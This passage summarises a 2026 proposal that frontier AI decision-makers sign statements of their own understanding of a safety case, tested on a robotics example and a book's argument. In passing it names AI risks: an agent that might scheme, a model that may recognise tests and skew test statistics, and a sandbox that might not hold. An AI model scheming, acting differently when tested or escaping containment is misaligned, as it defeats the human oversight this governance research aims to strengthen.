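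The third criticism concerns the people who make the decision. A developer can now use AI to write a long, coherent safety case that nobody in the company fully understands. In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that the person responsible should also have to justify the claim that their understanding is sufficient.

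The decision-maker would write a personal understanding statement about the system and its surroundings, the safety argument, the decision, and why the decision was framed that way. For each, they would show that they can explain it, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They would also state what they do not understand and whether that matters.

A residual doubt is different from a gap in the decision-maker's own understanding. If nobody knows whether a sandbox will hold against the next model, that is a residual doubt. But an engineer may know exactly how the sandbox works while the executive who approves the training run does not. If the executive has to record what they don't understand, an auditor can ask why they were willing to approve the run and whose judgment they relied on. Before the Challenger accident, having to keep such a record might have forced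 managers to say whether they understood the engineers' concerns about the seals.

Every argument about a complicated system relies on simplifications that are not strictly true, such as treating separate conversations as independent. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues call these felicitous falsehoods and ask the decision-maker to show that each is true enough for the decision at hand. That check would be a good place to question the use of test statistics for a model that may recognise tests.

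They tried the method on two examples. One was an invented robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for robots that work alongside people, where the danger was that the agent might scheme. The other was the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The method could be applied to both, and working through it led them to improve the analysis. The robotics example also showed that a customer like this company would benefit from a safety case for the underlying AI model, which it could build into its own safety case, but frontier developers do not currently supply one.

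Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers. Until someone does, nobody can tell whether a good signed statement reflects understanding or good preparation. Even an honest signer can list only the gaps in their understanding that they have noticed. An AI system could also draft a convincing statement, including a plausible list of things the signer does not understand, so auditors would need to question the signer in person.
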